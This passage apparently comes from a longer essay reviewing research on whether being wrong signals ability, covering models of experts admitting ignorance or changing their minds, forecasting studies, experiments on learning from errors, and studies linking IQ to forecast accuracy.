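People often can't choose the difficulty of the questions they must answer. An official who asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful may not know whether research has settled the matter, and the scientist has to respond. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) model this situation with experts who are either competent or incompetent and questions that are either answerable or not. A competent expert learns the truth if the question is answerable. An incompetent expert learns neither the truth nor whether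 the question is answerable.

Suppose that half of the experts are competent and half of the questions are answerable. Competent experts then lack an answer half of the time and incompetent ones always do, so a third of the experts without an answer are competent. An expert who guesses wrong has shown that he had no answer, which lowers the chance that he is competent from 50% to 33%. Saying "I don't know" lowers it by the same amount, because it reveals the same thing. Since a guess might be right, an expert who cares mainly about his reputation will guess.

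In this model, a wrong answer is fairly weak evidence of incompetence, because competent experts facing an impossible question guess no better than anyone else. A wrong answer is stronger evidence when most questions have answers. If 90% of questions are answerable, only one in eleven experts without an answer is competent. Admitting ignorance then also does more damage to an expert's reputation, so Backus and Little expect more bluffing in fields where more is known.

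In Backus and Little's model, checking experts' answers against the facts does not by itself make them honest. Checking whether the question was answerable helps more. A competent expert knows when it isn't, and can admit his ignorance because he expects the official to find out that he was right to. An incompetent expert who guesses risks giving a confident answer to an unanswerable question, which would count against him even if the answer happened to be correct. As with the researchers and their problems, the observer learns more from knowing how difficult the question was than from the error alone.

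In this deliberately simple model, experts either know the truth or know nothing. Real experts usually have partial evidence and can express it as a probability.

The blog post *Being Wrong Doesn't Mean You're Stupid and Bad (Probably)* argues, partly as a joke, that a single error is very weak evidence about a person. With its made-up inputs, learning that someone was wrong once raises the probability that they are both stupid and bad from 5% to 5.42%. One reader replied that how someone arrived at an opinion and how confidently they hold it can be much stronger evidence. Another clue is whether they give it up when better information arrives.

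### When a change of mind signals talent

Bezos thought that people who are right a lot often change their minds. The economist Wei Li, in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (2007), worked out when an observer should treat a change of mind as a sign of ability. In her main example, the owner of a company hires a consultant to find out whether a project will be profitable:

1. The consultant is either able or mediocre. He knows which, but the owner does not.
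2. He receives a first piece of information, which Li calls a signal, and reports whether it points to a good project or a bad one.
3. He receives a second, more accurate signal and makes a second report. He can report it honestly or repeat his first report.
4. The owner decides whether to invest, and later everyone finds out whether the project was good.
5. The owner uses the two reports and the outcome to judge how able the consultant is, which determines his pay on the next project.

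Suppose that an able consultant's first signal is right 70% of the time and his second 90%. A mediocre consultant's first signal is right 50% of the time, as Li assumes, and his second 60%. If both report honestly, each changes his mind whenever exactly one of his signals is wrong. This happens in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of cases for the able consultant and 50% for the mediocre one. A change of mind is then evidence against ability, because the able consultant is only 0.68 times as likely to make one.

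But mediocre consultants have a reason to hide their changes of mind. If a mediocre consultant hides half of his by repeating his first report, he visibly changes his mind in only 25% of cases, while the able consultant still does so in 34%. A visible change of mind is now evidence of ability, with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, even though the able consultant hasn't changed his behaviour.

Only the mediocre consultant would hide his changes, because repeating the first report is riskier for the able one. When the mediocre consultant's two signals disagree, the second is right 60% of the time. If he repeats his first report, he has a 40% chance of appearing to have been right all along and a 60% chance of appearing wrong twice. When the able consultant's signals disagree, the second is right 79% of the time (0.27/0.34), so repeating his first report would give him only a 21% chance of appearing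 to have been right all along.

Li's condition for this is that the able consultant "improves faster". If *p₀* and *p₁* are the accuracies of his two signals and *r* is the accuracy of the mediocre consultant's second signal, the condition is

(1 − r)/r ≥ p₀(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₀)]

The left side is the odds that the mediocre consultant's second signal is wrong when his two signals conflict, and the right side is the same odds for the able consultant. Here the odds are 0.67 and 0.26, so the condition holds. If it fails, the able consultant trusts his second signal less than the mediocre consultant trusts his own. If the able consultant's first signal is also accurate enough, both consultants repeat their first reports, and the owner learns nothing from the second reports.

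The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Li shows that a change of mind signals ability only if mediocre consultants hide more than (2p₀ − 1)(2p₁ − 1) of their own changes, which is 32% in the example. How much they hide depends on how their pay rises with their reputation. If a bad investment would be ruinous, the owner will act only on the advice of someone who is probably able. Consultants then earn nothing until their reputation passes some cut-off, above which pay rises with it. A mediocre consultant therefore has little to lose by hiding a change of mind in the hope of appearing right both times. If pay instead rises in a straight line with reputation, he hides fewer of his changes, and a change of mind remains a bad sign.

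The figure of one half is an illustration, not the equilibrium of Li's model (the point at which nobody gains by behaving differently). The next table shows why by giving the likelihood ratio for each record once the truth about the project is known.

| Consultant's two reports | Everyone honest | Mediocre hide half |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong, then right | 0.9 | 1.8 |
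| Right, then wrong | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Wrong both times | 0.15 | 0.09 |

If mediocre consultants hid half of their changes of mind, correcting an error would look better than having been right all along. They would then do better by reporting honestly, so they would hide less. With these accuracies, the share they hide can't exceed about 44%. Even at that limit, a change of mind is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from an able consultant, so it is weak evidence of ability.

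In Li's model, whether a change of mind counts for or against a consultant's ability depends on the stakes. Suppose that three in ten consultants are able. If a bad investment loses 1.2 times what a good one earns, Li's equations imply that in equilibrium mediocre consultants hide only about 2% of their changes of mind, so a change counts against ability. If a bad investment loses three times what a good one earns, they hide about 41%, and a change counts slightly in favour of ability. Li suggests that changes of mind may be valued in wars, political reforms and financial crises, and that consistency may be valued in routine forecasts of demand.

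The original error is still evidence against ability. In the illustration, able consultants' first reports are wrong 30% of the time and mediocre ones' 50%, so an early error has a ratio of 0.6 whatever happens later. Able consultants then correct 90% of their early errors and mediocre ones only 30%, which gives the correction a ratio of 3. Multiplying 0.6 by 3 gives the 1.8 in the table. The correction is stronger evidence for ability than the error is against it, so the model supports the claim that responding well to error is a sign of ability, but not the claim that making errors is.

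Li's result also requires consultants to know how able they are. If they know no more about their ability than the owner does, able and mediocre consultants face similar incentives, and in equilibrium consistency is always the better sign of ability. Many people early in their careers may be in this position. The model also doesn't predict that people who revise a lot will be more accurate. Li cites a 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann in which forecasters of US Treasury bill rates who made large revisions also made larger errors. This would fit her model if the forecasters reported honestly and few of them were very able.

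The pressure to appear consistent can waste good information. In one of Li's examples, only one consultant in a thousand is able, and that consultant's first signal is right 95% of the time. Mediocre consultants start with a useless signal and then get one that is right 90% of the time. When the two conflict, half of the time they still repeat the useless one to resemble the rare able consultant. The owner could remove this temptation by asking for a single report at the end, but she would then lose any information in the first signal.

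In an earlier model, people who change their minds fare worse. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to be seen as a fast learner. At first he exaggerates what he has learned, because a large departure from the common view suggests that he has good information of his own. Later he becomes too cautious and resists changing the investment when new information arrives. Li explains that a large change at that stage suggests his earlier choices were wrong, so admitting an error always hurts his reputation.

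The models differ because Li assumes that the able person's information improves faster than the mediocre person's. An early mistake then does limited damage, since even an able consultant has only a rough idea at the start. If nobody's information improves, everyone in her model repeats their first report, which is close to Prendergast and Stole's result. Which model applies therefore depends on the field. A doctor who revises a diagnosis after a decisive scan is closer to Li's able consultant than one who changes it after asking the patient the same questions again. Both models assume that observers draw the correct inference from what they see. In experiments on consistency, Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann have studied whether real observers do.

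### Correct predictions that signal poor judgement

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang use a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme events are rare, so people who take all the available information into account seldom predict them. People who overreact to a promising sign predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

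Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new products become huge hits. Early customers are enthusiastic about 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so only 7.5% of the 107 products with enthusiastic customers become hits. Emma knows this and never predicts a hit. Frank predicts a hit whenever he sees enthusiastic customers.

| Forecaster | Hits predicted correctly | Hits missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
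| Emma | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Frank | 8 | 2 | 99 | 101 |

A journalist looking for someone who foresaw a famous success will find Frank eight times and Emma never, even though Frank has made about ten times as many errors as Emma using the same evidence.

One kind of error here, the missed hit, does favour good judgement. Emma misses all ten hits and Frank misses two, so a missed hit is five times as likely to come from her. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the *Harvard Business Review*, Denrell (2013) gives the example of people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. He thinks they were probably being sensible, given what they knew, and that someone who had predicted record-breaking success would have been right without good grounds.

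Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts, with results consistent with their model. According to the interview, people in the experiments who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. Denrell said personality seemed to explain who made such bets, and Warwick Business School quotes him in *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* as mentioning tolerance for risk and for nonconformity. Those traits are different from a lack of knowledge, so a person might understand a field well and still forecast badly in it.

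The professional forecasts came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey and covered three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Forecasters who stayed close to the conventional view were the most accurate overall.

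Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which led him to conclude that people must have money to spend. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

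A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. This is a serious limitation, because a short period contains few extreme outcomes, and several of them may have had the same cause. According to the post, the study counted an outcome or a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. It found a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's average error and the share of their predictions that were both extreme and correct. The critic objected that people who often make extreme forecasts will naturally have large errors.

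This is a weak objection to the model, which predicts the correlation for exactly this reason, but it does limit what the correlation means. The measure favors people who make many extreme predictions, like Frank, and doesn't account for the share of those predictions that came true. Suppose Grace has better information than Emma and Frank, and uses it to pick out 8 of the 10 hits and only one of the other 990 products. She correctly predicts as many hits as Frank, with one false alarm instead of 99. A correct extreme prediction from someone like her would be a sign of skill. The *Wall Street Journal* results suggest that the survey contained more people like Frank than like Grace, but other fields might differ.

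Some of the extreme forecasts may also have reflected ambition instead of overreaction. Anyone who wants to finish first out of 55 has some reason to stray from the consensus, since a forecaster who agrees with everyone else can't do much better than they do. Denrell said he and Fang chose these forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic, unlike pundits who need television ratings, but that doesn't rule out a wish to finish first. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, attributes the extreme forecasts to irrational forecasters who "overreact to signals", which the survey data alone can't establish.

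Denrell and Fang's result counts against people who are often wrong, although it also makes a certain kind of success look bad. In their model, a correct extreme prediction is a bad sign because it tends to come from someone who has made many other predictions that failed. Forecasters with good judgement have smaller errors overall. Missing a rare hit is a good sign only because avoiding such misses would mean raising many more false alarms, as Frank does.

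A bold prediction can turn out wrong and still reflect well on the person who made it. Suppose a town gets more than 50 centimetres of snow on one day in a thousand. One forecaster predicts that much for tomorrow, another predicts less, and 48 centimetres fall. The second forecaster was right, but someone who knew nothing about the weather could make the same prediction every day and be right 999 times in a thousand. The first was wrong by two centimetres about one of the heaviest snowfalls in years. Most of us would rather consult her about the next storm, unless she predicts heavy snow every day.

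## Laboratory experiments on learning from mistakes

Models of how observers judge experts mostly treat ability as fixed and errors as evidence of it. But an error can also change what a person knows. To test this, psychologists have some learners make mistakes and others study without making any, then give everyone the same test. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group does. Learners who guess wrong and then see the answer usually remember it better than learners who only read it, but learners who guess wrong tend to learn less than those who guess right.

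### Wrong guesses before the answer

People who get a question wrong may know less about the subject, so a fair test needs questions that nobody can answer. In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) invented some, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?", about a war that never took place. In other experiments, they showed people a word such as "whale" and asked them to guess a loosely related word, in this case "mammal", and they excluded the rare trials on which someone guessed correctly. People also studied some questions and answers together without guessing. They later remembered more of the answers they had first guessed wrong than of those they had only studied.

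Trying to answer questions before reading a text seems to help people learn, and not only by pointing out what is important. *The pretesting effect* (Richland, Kornell and Kao, 2009) reports five experiments using an essay about vision. Some participants answered questions before reading it, while others got extra reading time instead. The researchers emphasised the tested ideas for both groups, for example with italics or bold type. The participants who had tried the questions first did better, even on the ones they had initially got wrong.

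Another possible explanation is that guessing brings related ideas to mind. Someone who sees "whale" may think of fish, oceans and blubber, which gives "mammal" more to connect with when it appears. But a correct guess would bring up related ideas too. The experiments by Kornell and his colleagues support the conclusion that trying to answer and failing is better than not trying. They don't support the stronger conclusion that Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong* drew from them, that pupils learn better if they have to make errors.

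Some researchers have claimed that even deliberate errors help people learn. In their experiments, students who wrote down a wrong answer on purpose, with the right one in front of them, remembered the material better than students who copied or underlined it. All of this evidence came from one research group and one population. *Erring on the Side of Caution* (Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2024) reports two independent, preregistered replications, neither of which reproduced the benefit.

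### Confident errors

In an experiment Butterfield and Metcalfe published in 2001, participants answered questions, stated their confidence in each answer, saw the correct answers and later took the test again. They were most likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, a result psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected those errors to be the hardest to correct.

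Scientific American gives the example of someone asked what colour amethyst turns when heated. If they hesitantly answer "blue", they are not very likely to remember that the correct answer is yellow. A confident mistake is more surprising, so people may pay more attention to the correction. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so they may already half know the right answer.

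The effect has held up in later work. In five experiments, the doctoral dissertation *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) reproduced it, found that delaying the feedback did not weaken it, and ruled out a few trick questions as the cause. Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, found it again with science questions. After a week, however, some people had forgotten the correction, and they were especially likely to go back to an error they had been sure of.

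Readiness to drop a confident error is not always a sign of good judgement. *Memory and truth* reports an experiment in which participants sometimes received false feedback. After an error, the correlation between confidence and later adoption of the feedback (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.26 when the feedback was true and 0.40 when it replaced one false answer with another. The difference was not statistically significant, and each figure came from only 24 people. Still, people who had made a confident error seem to have accepted the new answer whether or not it was true.

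Hypercorrection is also no reason to be overconfident, since a calibrated person has few confident errors to correct.

### Lessons and training that include errors

The learning scientist Manu Kapur has built a teaching method called productive failure around early mistakes. Before learning about standard deviation, for example, pupils might get several footballers' scoring records and have to invent a way to measure which player is most consistent. Most of their inventions don't work well. The teacher then explains the standard method and compares it with their attempts. In experiments, pupils in the comparison group get the explanation first and solve problems afterwards.

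*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons of this kind from 53 studies. On average, pupils who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than pupils who had the explanation first, so a typical pupil in the first group would score higher than about 64% of the second. The advantage was larger in studies that followed Kapur's design closely.

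According to Tech & Learning's *Study*, starting with problems had no such advantage for second and fifth graders, and starting with instruction worked equally well for teaching procedures. Struggling first helps pupils understand why the steps for calculating a standard deviation work, or apply them to a new problem, but it doesn't help them do the calculation itself. Researchers also can't tell from this comparison whether the benefit comes from failing or from exploring, because pupils who start with the problem do both.

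Research on adult training comes closer to separating the two. In error management training, trainees get basic information about, for example, a computer program, and then work on difficult tasks without help. The trainer tells them to expect errors and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combines 24 studies of the method, with 2,183 participants in total. It reports results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Positive values in the table favour error management training.

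| Studies included | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| Performance measured during training | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Test afterwards, any kind | 0.56 |
| Tasks similar to those in training | 0.20 |
| Tasks that need a new solution | 0.80 |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 0.58 |
| Compared with exploring, without encouragement of errors | 0.19 |

Letting trainees make mistakes helps most when they later face an unfamiliar problem. Someone who has only followed instructions for inserting a table in a document may not know what to do when the program behaves differently, while someone who has already got stuck has practised working out a solution. During training, the trainees who are learning more look no better than the others, so an observer could not tell from their mistakes which group would do better later.

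The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether people learn from making errors. Trainees in both groups explored on their own and made mistakes, and the main difference was that one group was told mistakes were welcome. The gain of 0.19 therefore comes mostly from how people treated their errors, not from having made them. In *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues compared all three methods in an experiment with 87 trainees, and the group told that errors were welcome did better than both of the others.

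In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese found that the training taught people to control their frustration and to plan, monitor and revise what they were doing, and that these two skills helped explain the better results. But in two of the 24 studies, people did clearly worse with the training (*d* = −0.73 and −0.44). In the first, participants searched an electronic database, where it is hard to tell whether a search has missed something useful. Across all the studies, the benefit was significant only for tasks with clear feedback, although the difference between clear and unclear feedback narrowly missed significance.

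Because all but one of the studies assigned people to training at random, they are good evidence of cause and effect. But 21 of the 24 taught software skills, and none measured performance on the job, so they provide little evidence about whether surgeons or company founders learn from their failures.

### The 85 percent rule

In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) derived how often a learner should make errors when learning to sort things into two categories. In a standard example of such a task, most of the dots on a screen move at random while a few drift in the same direction, and the learner must decide whether those few are going left or right.

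Let *Δ* be the strength of the true signal, so that a larger *Δ* means an easier task. The learner perceives *Δ* plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Errors happen when the noise is strong enough to reverse the signal. If we define skill as *β* = 1/*σ*, then

error rate = F(−βΔ)

where *F* gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner improves by gradient descent, which means making small adjustments in the direction that reduces the error rate fastest. The speed of learning then depends on how much a small gain in skill would reduce errors:

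speed of learning ∝ Δ × f(βΔ)

Here *f* is the height of the standard bell curve. If the task is very hard, *Δ* is close to zero, and a little more skill hardly helps because the learner is mostly guessing. If the task is very easy, *f* is close to zero because there are almost no errors left to remove. The product of *Δ* and *f* is largest when *βΔ* = 1, which gives an error rate of F(−1), or 15.87%. The learner is therefore right about 84% of the time, which the paper rounds to 85%.

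The same formula shows how much a learner loses by training at a different level of difficulty.

| Error rate in training | Speed of learning, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 16% | 100% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 0% |

The exact error rate therefore matters less than the rule's name suggests. Any rate between 10% and 25% is nearly as good, while a learner who is wrong almost half the time makes little progress.

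Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in computer simulations, not on people. One simulation used a perceptron, a simple neural network that changes only after it makes a mistake. Even this network learned fastest with an error rate of about 16%, rather than with as many mistakes as possible.

The rule covers a narrow class of learners and tasks. The best error rate rises to 18% or 25% if the noise follows certain other distributions, and the paper leaves tasks with more than two categories to future work. Some learners have no best level of difficulty. For example, a learner with perfect memory that weighs all its evidence by the rules of probability ends up with the same beliefs whether the hard examples come first or last.

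Even where the rule holds, it doesn't support the idea that frequent error is a sign of ability. As learners improve, they learn best from harder tasks, but the best error rate stays the same. A beginner and a master who both train at their ideal difficulty will make mistakes at the same rate, and only the difficulty of their tasks would distinguish them.

### Learning less from failure than from success

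The experiments on guessing compare people who guess wrong with people who don't guess. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) instead compared people who guessed wrong with people who guessed right, in five studies with 1,674 participants. In one version, participants saw two symbols from an invented script and guessed which one represented an animal. The experimenters told some participants that all their guesses were right and others that all their guesses were wrong. Because there were only two options, either message revealed the answer. Participants then saw the same symbols again and had to say, for example, which one represented a non-living object.

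The participants who had supposedly guessed wrong learned less, scoring 59% on the second round compared with 80% for the others, according to the careers site The Ladders. When telemarketers answered questions about customer service, those who had supposedly guessed wrong scored 48% and the others 62%. Guessing at random would give 50%, so the telemarketers apparently learned nothing from failure. The gap remained even when participants could earn a bonus ten times as large as their basic payment (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2022).

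Their explanation is that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Participants told they were wrong reported lower self-esteem, which statistically accounted for some of the gap in learning. They also remembered fewer of their own answers than people who received no feedback. When participants watched someone else play, they learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes.

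The effect is easy to reproduce but depends on the conditions. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) repeated the symbol task in two experiments with 260 people each. In the first, they changed how they described the payment but not the payment itself, and in the second, they changed the feedback.

| Condition | Score after "incorrect" | Score after "correct" | Gap (*d*) |
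|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $0.50 for each right answer | 52% | 88% | 1.23 |
| Lose $0.50 for each wrong answer | 70% | 79% | 0.26 |
| Feedback only | 62% | 86% | 0.71 |
| Feedback plus the correct answer | 75% | 85% | 0.31 |

The gaps in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant, though with 130 people in each row a moderate gap could still exist. The evidence for the effect of showing the correct answer is also weaker, because the drop from 0.71 to 0.31 was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences in personality and attitudes. People did not learn more from failure than from success in any of the four conditions.

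A more basic objection is that the scores may not measure learning. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that the second round reverses the questions. Suppose a participant guesses that the first symbol is the animal, ignores the feedback and sticks to that guess. She will say that the second symbol is the non-living object. This answer scores as right if the experimenter told her that her first guess was correct, and as wrong if the experimenter told her it was incorrect.

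This could produce a large gap even if both groups learned equally well. Suppose 40% of the answers in each group reflect what people learned from the feedback, and four in five of the remaining 60% match the first guess. The group that heard "correct" would then score 40% + 48% = 88%, and the group that heard "incorrect" would score 40% + 12% = 52%. These are the scores in the first row of the table. An experiment reported in the commentary also reproduced the gap without giving participants any feedback.

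*Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”* argues that people would behave this way only if they thought they should stick to their first intuition instead of updating it, and that this condition doesn't apply to the original task. The original finding about memory is harder to explain by consistency, since it concerns what people remembered choosing. The original finding about other people's failures fits both explanations, because an observer has no self-esteem at stake and no guess of their own to stick to.

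*Learning from failure* (2024), with six experiments and 1,306 participants, found the gap again whether the feedback referred to "your answer" or "the answer". If wounded pride were the main cause, we might expect the less personal wording to help.

Fishbach has since given more weight to the difficulty of the reasoning. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) describes a game with three boxes that contain a gain of $0.80, a gain of $0.20 and a loss of $0.20. Before choosing a box, players can find out where either the small gain or the loss is. Players who know where the loss is can avoid it and expect $0.50 on average, while those who know where the small gain is can expect at most $0.30. About a third of players still asked about the small gain. Nobody had failed yet, so hurt feelings can't explain the choice.

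Her review also reconciles the two groups of experiments. People learn less from failure than from success, but more from failure than from passive study. Teachers can use the second finding. Fishbach cites a 2025 study by Metcalfe and colleagues in which students who worked through their own errors did better on a state algebra exam than a control group. But neither finding suggests that someone who has often been wrong learned more than someone who answered the same questions correctly.

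Most people seem to overestimate how much failure helps. In the 11 studies in *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues, 2024), participants overestimated how often people who fail a professional exam pass it the next time, and how often patients improve their health after a crisis such as a heart attack. According to *The Failure Gap & Its Discontents* (McInroy, 2026), a forthcoming paper by some of the same researchers reports the same pattern. People who fail an exam the first time are less well prepared on average, so low pass rates on a second attempt don't prove that they learned nothing from failing. But the low rates do show that it is a mistake to assume that someone who failed has since caught up.

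### Whether abler people learn more from errors

Most of these experiments can't show whether learning from errors is a sign of ability. Random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in ability, so any difference between them comes from the errors or the feedback. The results mostly show that errors followed by feedback can help learners in general.

A few studies have compared people of different ability. Stanley Gully and colleagues (2002), whose study is included in Keith and Frese's meta-analysis, measured people's cognitive ability and trained them on a computer simulation of decision-making. Encouraging errors helped more able trainees more than less able ones, although trainees encouraged to make errors did worse on average than those in the other conditions. By contrast, Keith, Tobias Richter and Johannes Naumann (2010) found that ability mattered for solving new problems after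 guided training, but exploratory training allowed less able learners to solve them too.

People who know more about a subject may also learn better from their mistakes in it. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) tested students in an introductory horticulture course. Those who already knew more about the material tended to be more confident in their errors and to correct them more effectively. But students who know more tend to make fewer errors.

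Experience can also change how people react to bad news about their performance. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe a study in which students heard that their recycling habits were poor. Members of an environmental club then became more likely to donate to environmental causes, while the average student gave less. The club members were more committed, though not necessarily more intelligent.

Researchers have also recorded how the brain responds to errors. When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second. A slower positive signal follows and is stronger when the person notices the mistake. Jason Moser and colleagues (2011) found that students who believed intelligence can grow had a larger positive signal and were more accurate immediately after an error. Jacob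 Hirsh and Michael Inzlicht (2010) found a larger negative signal in students with better grades.

The first of these results concerns beliefs about intelligence, not intelligence itself, and grades depend on effort as well as ability. The errors were also mostly slips, not false beliefs. Both signals measure how strongly a person's brain reacts to each error, so someone with a strong reaction could still make very few errors.

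## Intelligence test scores, calibration and changes of mind

In studies of forecasts about life expectancy, inflation and world politics, people with high scores on intelligence tests make smaller errors than people with low scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent error were a sign of intelligence. The link between test scores and accuracy is moderate, though, and in forecasting tournaments a person's past accuracy predicts their later accuracy better than intelligence tests do.

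### IQ and survival forecasts

The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing regularly interviews a representative sample of people over 50. Interviewers ask them to estimate their chance, from 0 to 100%, of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. The economist Chris Dawson compared the answers 3,946 people gave between 2002 and 2019 with official life tables, which show the average chance for people of the same age and sex. If a 65-year-old man gives himself a 70% chance of reaching 80 and the table gives 60%, his error is 10 percentage points.

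*IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (Dawson, 2025) reports that people who did better on memory, number and word tasks made substantially smaller errors. The average error was about 18 points. ZME Science's *High IQ people are strikingly better at forecasting the future* gives an average of around 12 points at the high end of the IQ scale and over 26 at the low end. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that the lowest-scoring 2.5% made errors more than twice as large as those of the highest-scoring 2.5%.

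*People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Dawson as saying that low scorers were "just more wrong in both optimistic and pessimistic directions", though he had thought they might be too optimistic. Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next.

These errors are gaps between a person's answer and a statistical average, and Dawson did not check when people died. A man whose father and brothers all died of heart disease at 60 is right to give himself worse odds than the average. Dawson adjusted for smoking, drinking, illnesses and the ages at which people's parents died, but people must know other things about their own risks that these adjustments miss. Such knowledge could explain the results only if low scorers had more of it than high scorers, which seems unlikely. It also would not easily explain why low scorers'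 answers were less consistent.

### The genetic analysis

Schooling or wealth might produce both high test scores and realistic forecasts. To test whether intelligence itself makes the difference, Dawson used a method called Mendelian randomization, which treats genes as a kind of natural experiment:

1. Large genetic studies have identified many DNA variants that are slightly more common in people with high IQs. Adding up a person's variants, each weighted by the strength of its link with IQ, gives a polygenic score.
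2. Conception fixes these variants, so a person's later schooling or income can't change them.
3. If people with higher polygenic scores have higher IQs and also make smaller errors, dividing the second difference by the first gives an estimate of how much IQ reduces errors.

By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in IQ (about 15 points) reduces errors by nearly 20%. Dawson's estimates from the test scores alone are roughly 10%, depending on the sample and on what he adjusted for. The highest and lowest 2.5% of scorers are at least four standard deviations apart. Over that distance, a reduction of nearly 20% per standard deviation makes the low scorers' errors a little over twice as large as the high scorers', while a reduction of 10% makes them only about one and a half times as large. The claim that they are more than twice as large therefore seems to depend on the genetic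 analysis.

The analysis assumes that the polygenic score is related to IQ, which Dawson could check. It also assumes that nothing else affects both a person's variants and their forecasts. Children inherit their parents' variants by chance, so genetic differences between siblings are close to random. But Dawson compared people from different families, and parents who carry these variants may also bring up their children differently. As the essay *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* explains, polygenic scores include variants that have no effect on the person carrying them and are merely more common in some families or groups. Adjusting for the parents' education and occupation barely changed Dawson's estimate, but this removes only the differences that education and occupation capture.

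The last assumption is that the variants affect forecasts only through IQ. PsyPost's *Scientists report the first molecular evidence* describes David Hill and Ian Deary's finding that some of the genetic influences on childhood intelligence also affect how long people live. Variants that made people healthier might also make them more confident of a long life. People in Dawson's sample put their odds about six points below the life-table figures on average, so more confidence would bring their answers closer to the tables without any improvement in judgement. But greater confidence should also make overestimates larger, and people with higher genetically predicted IQs made smaller overestimates too.

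Dawson thinks the result would hold for younger people and other kinds of forecast, but told Dolan that he has no evidence for this.

### Inflation forecasts

Francesco D'Acunto and colleagues studied inflation forecasts. They linked the intelligence test scores of Finnish men called up for military service to the men's later answers in a survey about inflation. The researchers could check these forecasts against the inflation that followed, so the study avoids the main weakness of the life tables. Errors fell steadily as IQ rose. This pattern held for both verbal and numerical ability, and differences in education and income did not explain it.

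In further tasks, people with lower scores knew less about what inflation is and tended to think of the prices of particular goods. They were also worse at predicting a series of numbers that drifts back to its average after each jump. Part of the gap therefore comes from a lack of knowledge, which a good explanation might reduce.

### From Tetlock's experts to forecasting tournaments

Most people who answer surveys have little reason to think hard about inflation, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 of them to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a coup removing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

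The experts often failed to do better than simple statistical rules. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that they were also persistently overconfident, and no more accurate in their own specialities than people forecasting outside theirs. Tetlock found that style of thinking mattered more than credentials. The experts he called "foxes", who drew on many smaller ideas, were less overconfident than those he called "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea.

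Tetlock's experts had little training in stating probabilities and seldom got prompt feedback. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services started a tournament that provided more of both. Five university teams competed to forecast world events, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the referee in the Linda experiments. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed, after which they received a Brier score.

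These forecasters were much better calibrated than Tetlock's experts. Moore and colleagues found that across 494,552 forecasts over three years, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3%, and by about 1% among trained forecasters who worked in teams. As news came in, people became more confident and more accurate at about the same rate.

### What predicts accuracy

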